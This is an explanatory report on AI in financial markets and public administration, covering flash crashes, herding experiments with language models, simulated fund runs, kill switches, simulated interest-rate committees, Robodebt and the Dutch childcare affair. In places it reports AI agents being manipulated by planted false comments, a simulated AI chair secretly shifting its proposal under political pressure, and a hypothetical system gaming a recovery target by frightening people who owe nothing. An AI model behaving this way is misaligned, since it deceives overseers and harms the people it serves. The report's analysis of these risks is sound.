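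At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many firms' programs had stopped trading because the price moves looked like errors. This left few serious offers to buy or sell. Over the next quarter of an hour or so, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

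The regulators' account may be incomplete. Prosecutors later argued that a London trader's fake orders had added to the selling pressure, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. But the account is good evidence that trading programs can amplify one another even when none of them learns, and that they can also do damage by stopping. A firm protects itself by pausing when prices look wrong, but if most firms pause together, sellers have few buyers.

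### Knight Capital in August 2012

An SEC order of October 2013 describes how a single program failed at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician copied new trading software to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, customers' orders therefore activated the old function, which no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold and so kept trading after those orders were filled.

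In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run the old function too. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before trading began, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

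Knight lost a large amount of money to the firms that traded with it, but the wider market hardly suffered. Its program was locked, meaning it did not change its own rules as it ran, so a bar on self-optimising systems would not have prevented the loss. Such a bar would not have prevented the flash crash either.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

Economists say a trader herds when she ignores her own information and copies others, not merely when she sells at the same time as they do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested whether language models do this. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

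The participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint about which it is, and the hint is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. One participant at a time buys a unit, sells a unit or does nothing. The others see that choice, and the price adjusts.

In the first version, everyone knows that news has arrived, and the price adjusts fully to each trade, so traders do best by following their own hints. In the second version, whoever sets the price thinks that news is unlikely and adjusts it slowly, so copying other traders can be profitable. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. A trader with a bad hint should still value the asset at about 69, because the two buyers probably had good hints, so she should ignore her hint and buy.

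Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon:

| | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the trader chose not to trade after at least one of the two possible hints. The models never herded, and when they ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

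Part of this independence was a mistake. In the first version, two purchases raise the price to about 84, and a trader with a good hint should then value the asset at about 93 and buy. A model with the same hint that overlooked the other traders' hints would value the asset at 70 and sell. Hansen and Lee found that nearly two thirds of the models' written explanations used only the private hint.

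The models did herd after the researchers told them when copying would be the most profitable choice. In the second version, they then copied the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Asking a model to act as a professional trader who maximises profit made little difference. A real firm can't tell its agent in advance when copying will be profitable, but it can train the agent on past trades and reward profit. The experiment therefore suggests that today's models tend not to herd by default, and that firms would have a reason to train them to herd when it is profitable.

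Hansen and Lee also swapped the meaning of familiar colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. After the swap, a quarter of the decisions were plainly wrong, and one model made all of these errors. The most advanced of the four models was unaffected.

### When every model reads the same news

Traders can also move together because they interpret the same information in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separated the trades each model made that corrected a wrong price from its other trades. These other trades do no harm if the models differ, because one model's unjustified purchase cancels another's unjustified sale, but they don't cancel out if the models are similar.

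Let *σ*² be the variance of this leftover trading for a single model, *ρ* the average correlation between models and *N* the number of models. The variance of their average is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

As more models join the market, the variance of their combined error falls, but only to a floor set by the correlation between their errors. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of about 0.010. With this correlation, the combined error of 100 models is typically only about 31% smaller than that of one model, compared with 90% smaller if their errors were unrelated.

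These figures come from giving seven models 64 trading scenarios each. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning had more similar leftover trading. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. Supervisors might therefore achieve very little by requiring banks to use different suppliers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The leftover trading also included the models' possibly sensible responses to price trends and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models, which removed much of the random variation that would make real agents act differently.

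Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which language models traded alongside participants that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each model saw an estimate of it. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the models agreed with one another and their information was good.

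In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. With only language models in the market, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when all agents traded at random. The most capable of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With bland, mixed comments, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

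The false comments told the agents what to do, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions. The market also had no trader who doubted the story and bought at the low price, as some people would. But criminals could plant such a story, and agents that read the web would find it. The result is a good reason to worry about agents relying on the same information, even if each model is excellent on its own.

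### A run on a simulated fund

Investors can also start a run, in which each withdraws money because others might. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of May 2026 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared how Q-learning programs and language models behave when a run is possible.

Fifty investors have each put 1 into a fund, and 30 of them can choose to leave early or stay. Anyone who leaves gets 1 back. To pay each of them, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it must sell in a hurry. If *W* investors leave and the economy's strength is *θ*, between 0 and 1, each investor who stays receives:

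(50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

When the fund's strength is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 investors leave and about 0.79 if all the other 29 leave. The fund is sound, but an investor who expects a run should leave too. In theory, everyone should leave when the strength is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those levels, the right choice depends on what the others do.

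The Q-learning programs, which work much like Calvano's pricing programs, coordinated well at first. All 30 left when the strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. The researchers then added a risk of default by making the fund pay double with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The programs began to leave at almost every strength, even when staying was clearly better.

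This happened because of how the programs learn. Suppose the strength is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each default lowers a program's estimate of that value by 10%, so five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94. Leaving always pays 1, so the program leaves, and its estimate is rarely corrected. Each investor who leaves also makes staying worse for the rest. Locking the programs after training would preserve the error.

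The language model investors were 30 separate runs of one DeepSeek model. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated the average return. In the middle range, however, they split despite identical instructions. Some predicted that the others would stay, so they stayed too, while others assumed the worst case and left. When each received slightly different private information about the economy, they converged on the same rule and behaved almost exactly as theory predicts.

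This is the strongest evidence here for treating self-optimising systems as a special danger, but it comes from one very simple kind of learning. A firm would lose money if its program pulled out of sound funds, so it would have a reason to fix the program, but it would have no such reason to fix one that learned to collude.

### Where the experiments conflict

Hansen and Lee expect AI to make investors' reactions more varied, whereas Ross and colleagues expect it to make them more alike. Both could be right about their own experiments. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a different hint, so models that relied on their hints would act differently from one another, while Ross and colleagues gave everyone the same comments. If models ignore what other traders do but all respond to the same news, they would not be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, but they could still crash a market together.

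Anand and colleagues' finding that identical copies of a model disagreed is harder to explain. The copies disagreed when the right answer depended on guessing what others would do, and very small differences in computation were enough to change the guess. Ross and colleagues' averaging would have hidden such differences.

All three studies leave out things that make real crashes worse. Their traders use no borrowed money, so no lender forces them to sell when prices fall. Each experiment has a single asset or fund, so losses can't spread. People and AI agents never trade against each other, and the experiments lack the instructions, training and risk limits that real firms would add. The experiments are useful for finding mechanisms, but regulators can't use them to estimate how likely a crash is. There is also little evidence from real markets, because firms still rarely let language models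 trade by themselves.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The experiment will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones built on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's page lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

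### What officials conclude

Officials have warned about this danger but have not yet measured it. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI agents at different institutions could amplify volatility and shortages of liquidity, meaning the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much, when they respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Two weeks earlier, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The summary of the Bank's report puts more emphasis on cyber attacks, operational failures and dependence on the same technology suppliers.

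Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reached a similar view. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 features of AI that could worsen such risks. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few providers second, the use of similar models third and speed fifth. They recommended stronger circuit breakers and recalibrated capital and liquidity requirements, but acknowledged that all their proposals need further analysis.

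### Controls that already exist

The EU's rules for trading algorithms, RTS 6, work in stages:

1. Before an order leaves the firm, software blocks it if its price, value or size is outside set limits, or if the firm is sending too many messages.
2. If a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the software disables it until a designated person turns it back on.
3. While the algorithm trades, staff monitor it in real time, with alerts that must arrive within five seconds of a problem.
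4. In an emergency, the firm uses its "kill functionality" to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

A kill switch that cancels orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell billions of dollars of shares.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of 2010 makes the broker that connects a trader to an exchange responsible for similar checks. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and any that look mistaken or duplicated. It must control these checks itself rather than rely on the customer's software. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the company $12 million for breaking it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit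 to anything that could stop an order.

Circuit breakers apply to everyone who trades. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close until the next day. Market-wide halts happened four times in March 2020. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. In the EU, each trading venue must be able to pause trading after a sharp move and sets its own thresholds.

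| Control | Knight Capital | The flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each firm's orders | Would probably have stopped it early | Little help, because the danger came from many firms' orders together |
| Kill switch at one firm | Would have reduced the loss | Could have stopped the fund manager's program, if anyone had recognised the problem in time |
| Circuit breaker | Little help, because most of the shares moved too little | A five-second pause helped end the fall in the E-Mini |

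A supervisor who worries about many similar agents should therefore trust circuit breakers more than any firm's own limits. Opponents of special rules can cite this in their favour, because a circuit breaker works the same way whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent is selling.

### Stopping every AI agent at once

Breeden suggested going further in June, when she said officials were considering "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). She didn't specify whether such a halt would apply to all traders or only to AI.

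Halting trading only for AI agents could deepen a crash. Suppose agents are trying to sell €50 million of a bond and people are trying to sell another €30 million. Offers to buy total €50 million, including €45 million from agents, so buyers can absorb five eighths of the sales. If the authorities switch off the agents, people still want to sell €30 million, but only €5 million of offers to buy remain, enough for one sixth. Removing AI agents is therefore more dangerous in markets that rely more on them to buy when others sell.

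Stopping everyone avoids this imbalance, but investors who need cash can't get it, and firms may be left with half-finished trades. If trading halts after a bank buys a bond but before it sells a futures contract to protect itself against a fall in the bond's price, the bank is exposed until trading resumes. Pauses can also make related prices unreliable. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds struggled to do so, because many of those shares weren't trading.

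A known threshold for halting trading may also cause the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in share prices and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, as investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance. The regulator suspended the system that evening. A self-optimising agent could also learn to sell early if selling after a 4% fall scored better than waiting.

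The authorities would also need to know which orders came from AI. EU trading venues already require firms to label orders that an algorithm generated, so a venue could block all algorithmic orders, but the label doesn't show whether the algorithm is an AI model. A flash crash lasts only a few minutes, which is hardly enough time for an official to establish that AI models are faulty. An automatic trigger based on prices would be fast enough, but it couldn't distinguish a price fall caused by faulty models from one caused by bad news.

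A partial halt might do less harm. When a share falls 10% in a day, the United States already restricts short selling (selling borrowed shares) to prices above the best current offer to buy. A similar rule could stop agents from selling at any price while letting them keep buying. It would still trap a fund that had to sell to repay its investors.

Authorities can also check before a crisis whether AI agents behave too much alike. Ross and colleagues recommend auditing groups of models for correlated behaviour as well as testing each one. In a simulated market, a supervisor could send the agents of 40 funds the same false report about a bank and count how many sell. If 38 sell, no fund has broken a rule, but the supervisor knows that the funds' separate limits offer little protection. She could then require all 40 funds to accept lower limits or hold more cash in reserve.

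## Whether AI can be trusted with public economic decisions

A supervisor who monitors the AI agents of 40 funds may want AI of her own, because no person can read the funds' trades as fast as they arrive. But investors who distrust a fund's software can move their money, while a fund can't choose another supervisor and a family can't claim its benefits from another office. People therefore have to live with a public body's mistakes unless they can get it to correct them.

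### Six questions for a financial authority

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann propose six questions for deciding when a financial authority can rely on AI, in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*:

1. Does the AI have enough data to learn from?
2. Do the rules stay fixed, or might the authorities change them in response to events?
3. Can someone give the AI clear objectives?
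4. Would one official or authority normally decide, or do several have to agree?
5. Can anyone establish who is responsible for a mistake?
6. Would a mistake be catastrophic?

They grade a range of tasks, from checking for fraud to managing a global crisis. The first row below is theirs. The next two use their grades for the closest tasks, which are routine risk management and severe market turmoil. They don't grade interest-rate decisions, so the last row applies their questions to those.

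| Task | Data | Rules | Objectives | Who decides | Responsibility | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Ample | Almost fixed | Clear | One authority | Mostly clear | Small |
| Routine bank supervision | Ample | Almost fixed | Mostly clear | One authority | Clear | Moderate |
| Lending to banks in a crisis | Rare | May all change | Complex | Several authorities | Often unclear | Severe |
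| Interest rates | Many statistics, few decisions | Fairly stable | Clear aims, but no weights | One committee | Clear | Severe, but often correctable |

Crisis lending is poorly suited to AI on every question. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43. The law may also change while the decision is being made, as it did in Switzerland when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Government ministers usually take charge at that point, because only they have the legitimacy to bypass a law or redistribute large sums.

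For routine supervision, Danielsson and Uthemann see no objection in principle to an AI taking enforcement action against a bank, once the AI can explain its decisions. But they think it would be hard to hold the AI to account. An authority can retrain or dismiss a human supervisor who makes a serious mistake, but if it switches off the AI, it may have nobody left who can do the work.

They also doubt that an authority could use AI for advice while leaving the decisions to people. If the AI does all the monitoring and presents an official with one sensible option and one apparent disaster, the official has little choice but to accept the sensible one. The experiments on human reviewers somewhat support this worry. The grades are the judgement of two economists in 2023, and they are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of how well today's systems perform them.

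### A language model as a bank's cash manager

The closest real test of the hypothetical treasury agent's job is in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025). The decisions tested are a commercial bank's, but they matter to the public because central banks run many of the largest payment systems and lend to the banks that use them. Aldasoro and Desai gave OpenAI's o3 model a few sentences about a bank's position and asked what it would do, running each of three situations ten times.

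| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments to make. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Hold both payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 to make. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send only the $1 | 9 |
| The bank must choose its starting funds, which cost 1.5%. It has to pay $5 now and probably $10 next period, and will probably receive $5 each time. | Set aside $5 | 8 |

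The model had no special training in payments, and it answered as a cautious cash manager would. In a separate test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in an online questionnaire by itself and tended to refer suspicious payments to a person. These included $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1–5 million.

The o3 model's reasoning is weaker than its consistency suggests. In the second situation, if the incoming money doesn't arrive, the bank has too little for the urgent payment whether it has sent the $1 (leaving $9) or the $2 (leaving $8). If the money does arrive, the bank has at least $10 either way. By sending the $1, the model therefore took the same risk of falling short and settled less. In the third situation, it considered the case in which both incoming payments fail and gave a probability of 0.045%. But the bank would be $5 short if *either* failed, and the chance of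 that happening when the $10 is due is about 1.8%. Setting aside $5 still looks sensible, but a supervisor who relied on the model's explanation would have underestimated the risk.

The model also held back the two small payments in seven of ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only one in a thousand. The question didn't give the cost of a delay, so no answer was strictly wrong. But if every bank waited like this, very little money would move. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that they considered only the bank's own costs, and suggest further work on how several agents would interact. In their working paper, they suggest that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. In the later journal version, they say more cautiously that such models "may assist" with it.

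### Simulated interest-rate committees

The 12 voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee set American interest rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the committee with 12 copies of the language model GPT-4o. Each copy received a real member's biography and views, along with the economic data available at the time. The copies discussed the economy, then interest rates, and then voted on a proposal from the simulated chair.

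The researchers simulated 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, resetting the simulation to the real interest rate before each one. The simulated decision differed from the real one by 0.083 percentage points on average. The Committee usually leaves rates alone, so even predicting "no change" every time gives an average error of only 0.126 points. The 74 meetings at which the rate changed are a better test. The simulation's average error there was 0.128 points, compared with 0.37 for predicting no change.

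GPT-4o could recall 97% of the real decisions when asked, so it might have been remembering the answers. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue against this because the errors were about the same for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended. But they also report that an earlier version of the system got the direction wrong in its recorded forecasts for both the April and June 2026 meetings. The final version gets both right, but only in hindsight. They have begun to publish forecasts before each meeting, which will be a much fairer test.

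A similar simulation in *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024. The Committee held 16 scheduled meetings in those years, so this is equivalent to 15 correct out of 16. It left rates unchanged at nine of the 16.

Both studies measure how well AI copies the Committee, not how well it sets interest rates. If the Committee raised rates too late, a simulation that did the same would score well. The biggest errors also came when good judgement mattered most. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Committee made an emergency cut of one percentage point, taking rates to about 0.125%, while the simulated committee cut them only to 0.78%. The six questions give reason to expect such errors in rare events.

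Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested political pressure. In one experiment, the president wanted a rate one percentage point lower, and the simulated chair secretly shifted its proposal towards that rate. The other members voted the proposal down, and the final rate hardly changed. But when the president campaigned in public for a lower rate, the members' own preferred rates fell by about a tenth of a point, although the campaign contained no economic information. They rose by about as much when the president demanded an increase. A government might therefore be able to get lower rates from an AI central bank through public pressure alone, and if it controlled the software, it could rewrite the instructions.

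### Tax rates found by trial and error

Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, told the G7's finance ministers and central bankers that authorities could ultimately use AI to improve tax systems. The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist*, which Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and three colleagues published in its final form in 2022. In their simulated economy, workers with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses. A planning program sets tax rates for seven bands of income and divides the revenue equally among the workers. Everyone learns by reinforcement learning. The workers look for ways to earn more with less effort, and the planner looks for the tax rates with the highest score:

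*score* = equality × productivity

Equality is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything, and productivity is the economy's total income.

In a 2020 version of the study, the planner's tax rates scored 16% higher than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some of the simulated workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. But when people recruited online replaced the simulated workers, the planner's rates scored about the same as Saez's, so most of the advantage seems to have depended on the simulated workers.

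*LLM Economist*, a 2025 study by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaced the earlier simulated workers with up to 100 language model agents whose incomes and backgrounds follow American census data. Its planner also did better than Saez's formula by the researchers' measure. These workers are more realistic and can vote on who acts as the planner, but they still can't move abroad or hire a tax lawyer. Nobody has shown that either system would improve a real country's taxes.

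### Robodebt

Governments have much more experience of using automation to run benefits than to set policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and assume the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

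Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and applies that figure even to the fortnights when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

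Robodebt applied a simple, fixed rule and didn't learn from its results. It automated the step from finding a mismatch in the records to raising a debt. Staff used to investigate mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records, but under Robodebt the people affected had to find payslips that might be several years old.

A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

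A bar on self-optimising systems would not have covered Robodebt, and the EU's definition of AI probably excludes it as well. A law requiring an official to approve every debt would have covered it, but an official who saw only the averaged income, and not the payslips, would have had no reason to object.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair did involve a learning system. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

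The model influenced whom officials investigated, but officials decided who owed money, and they interpreted the law very harshly. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If a mother received €12,000 in benefits and was supposed to contribute €2,000, but could prove that she had paid only €1,800, the tax authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. In one case, officials suspected fraud at a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it.

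A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. It had estimated about 26,000 victims, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model, because officials also chose targets in other ways and the harsh rule applied to everyone they caught. But a law requiring a human decision would not have prevented the affair, since people were already making the decisions. Banning the use of nationality in the score would have removed one source of discrimination, but the families would also have needed a rule limiting repayment to what they owed.

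### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have gone further than any other country in giving AI a public office. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an avatar called Diella in September 2025 as a minister who would oversee public procurement, with tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Firstpost reported that ministries would gradually hand over the awarding of tenders, and that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be.

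Diella's ministerial title has little legal substance. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could stand for parliament. The president's decree assigned Rama to set up and run the virtual minister, so a person remains responsible. The opposition still called the appointment unconstitutional, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. The court case is about the avatar's face and voice, which belong to an actor who says she agreed only to their use in an online assistant. More recently, Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message (24 ore, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).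 Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes, and says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Albania is further along with a more routine use of AI. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) notes that the government already uses it to translate its laws and align them with the EU's.

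Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though no one had been indicted by August. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

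Even if the officials are innocent, the case points to a weakness in the plan. The people who write the software's instructions and tenders can still take bribes, even though the software can't. Suppose an official requires bidders for a road contract to own a type of machine that only his cousin's firm has. An AI that applies that requirement correctly will give the cousin's firm the contract. To prevent this, someone outside the official's agency would have to check the requirements before bidding starts.

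### Who chooses the objective

The treasury agent had a simple objective, which was to reduce the bank's costs. Public bodies usually have several aims, and the law may not say how to balance them. American law tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. An AI that set interest rates would need something more exact, such as a formula for the loss it should keep as low as possible:

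*L* = (inflation − 2)² + *λ* × (excess unemployment)²

Here *λ* (lambda) is the weight on unemployment. Suppose that raising interest rates would lower inflation to 2.5% but push unemployment two points above normal, while leaving rates unchanged would keep inflation at 4% and unemployment half a point above normal. The loss is 0.25 + 4*λ* if rates rise and 4 + 0.25*λ* if they don't. The AI should raise rates if *λ* is below 1 and leave them unchanged if it is above 1. Better forecasts can't determine what *λ* should be, because choosing it means judging how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation.

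Committees make this judgement without writing it down. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a committee's decisions over a year in which inflation was high and unemployment was rising. In one run they replaced four of the 12 members with people known for worrying most about inflation, and in another with people known for worrying less about it. The economic data were identical, but the interest rate ended the year at 4.06% in the first run and 2.38% in the second. Whoever chose *λ* for an AI central bank would have at least as much influence as whoever appointed those four members, and the public would be less likely to notice.

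*The AI Economist* makes a similar choice when it multiplies equality by productivity. Suppose one tax system gives an equality of 0.8 and a productivity of 1,000, and another gives 0.6 and 1,300. The first scores higher, by 800 to 780. Using the square root of equality, which gives it less weight, would put the second ahead by about 1,007 to 894. Economics doesn't determine which formula is right.

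A legislature could vote on a formula for weighing inflation against unemployment and leave the calculation to software. Britain already does something similar, since the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. Such a vote would answer much of the legitimacy argument for barring AI. But legislators would have to choose the weights before knowing what events they would apply to, and the formula wouldn't help them decide whether to rescue a bank.

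### When the measure replaces the aim

Even a well-chosen aim is hard to measure, and optimising the measure can defeat the aim. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO won a naval war game partly by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet more manoeuvrable. Danielsson and Uthemann use the example to argue that an authority can't foresee everything it would have to forbid.

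A benefits office could run into the same problem with its letters. Suppose it tells a self-optimising system to recover as much overpaid money as possible, and the system tries two letters on 1,000 people each. In each group, 300 people owe €500 and the rest owe nothing. The first letter politely asks for evidence, and 250 of the 300 pay, which brings in €125,000. The second threatens legal action and barely mentions the right to appeal. It gets 280 of the 300 to pay, but 200 people who owe nothing also pay €500 each because they are frightened. The second letter brings in €240,000, so the system uses it for everyone. That total includes €100,000 that the office had no right to, but the system can't subtract it, because it can't distinguish people who owed the money from those who didn't but paid without appealing.

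Human officials follow proxies too. Robodebt's managers pursued savings without a learning system, and Dutch officials were similarly intent on catching fraud. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people share many of AI's difficulties, and they expect AI to do some of the work much better.

Unlike software, officials can object to a bad target, but this is a limited safeguard because their objections can be ignored. Australian government lawyers warned in 2014 that the averaging behind Robodebt had no legal basis, and a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote in 2017 that the authority had treated parents wrongly. Both warnings went unheeded for years. The better argument against software is scale, since it can send a harsh letter to every claimant in the country on the same morning, whereas a harsh official mistreats only the people whose cases she handles.

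Software also has an advantage here, because someone has to write down its objective. A legislature can require the benefits office to publish that objective, which is impossible with an official's private idea of what her manager wants. The office can also measure what the score leaves out. If it fully investigated 100 randomly chosen people who had paid after the threatening letter, it would probably find that about 42 of them had owed nothing. It could then refund everyone who had paid without owing anything and stop sending the letter.
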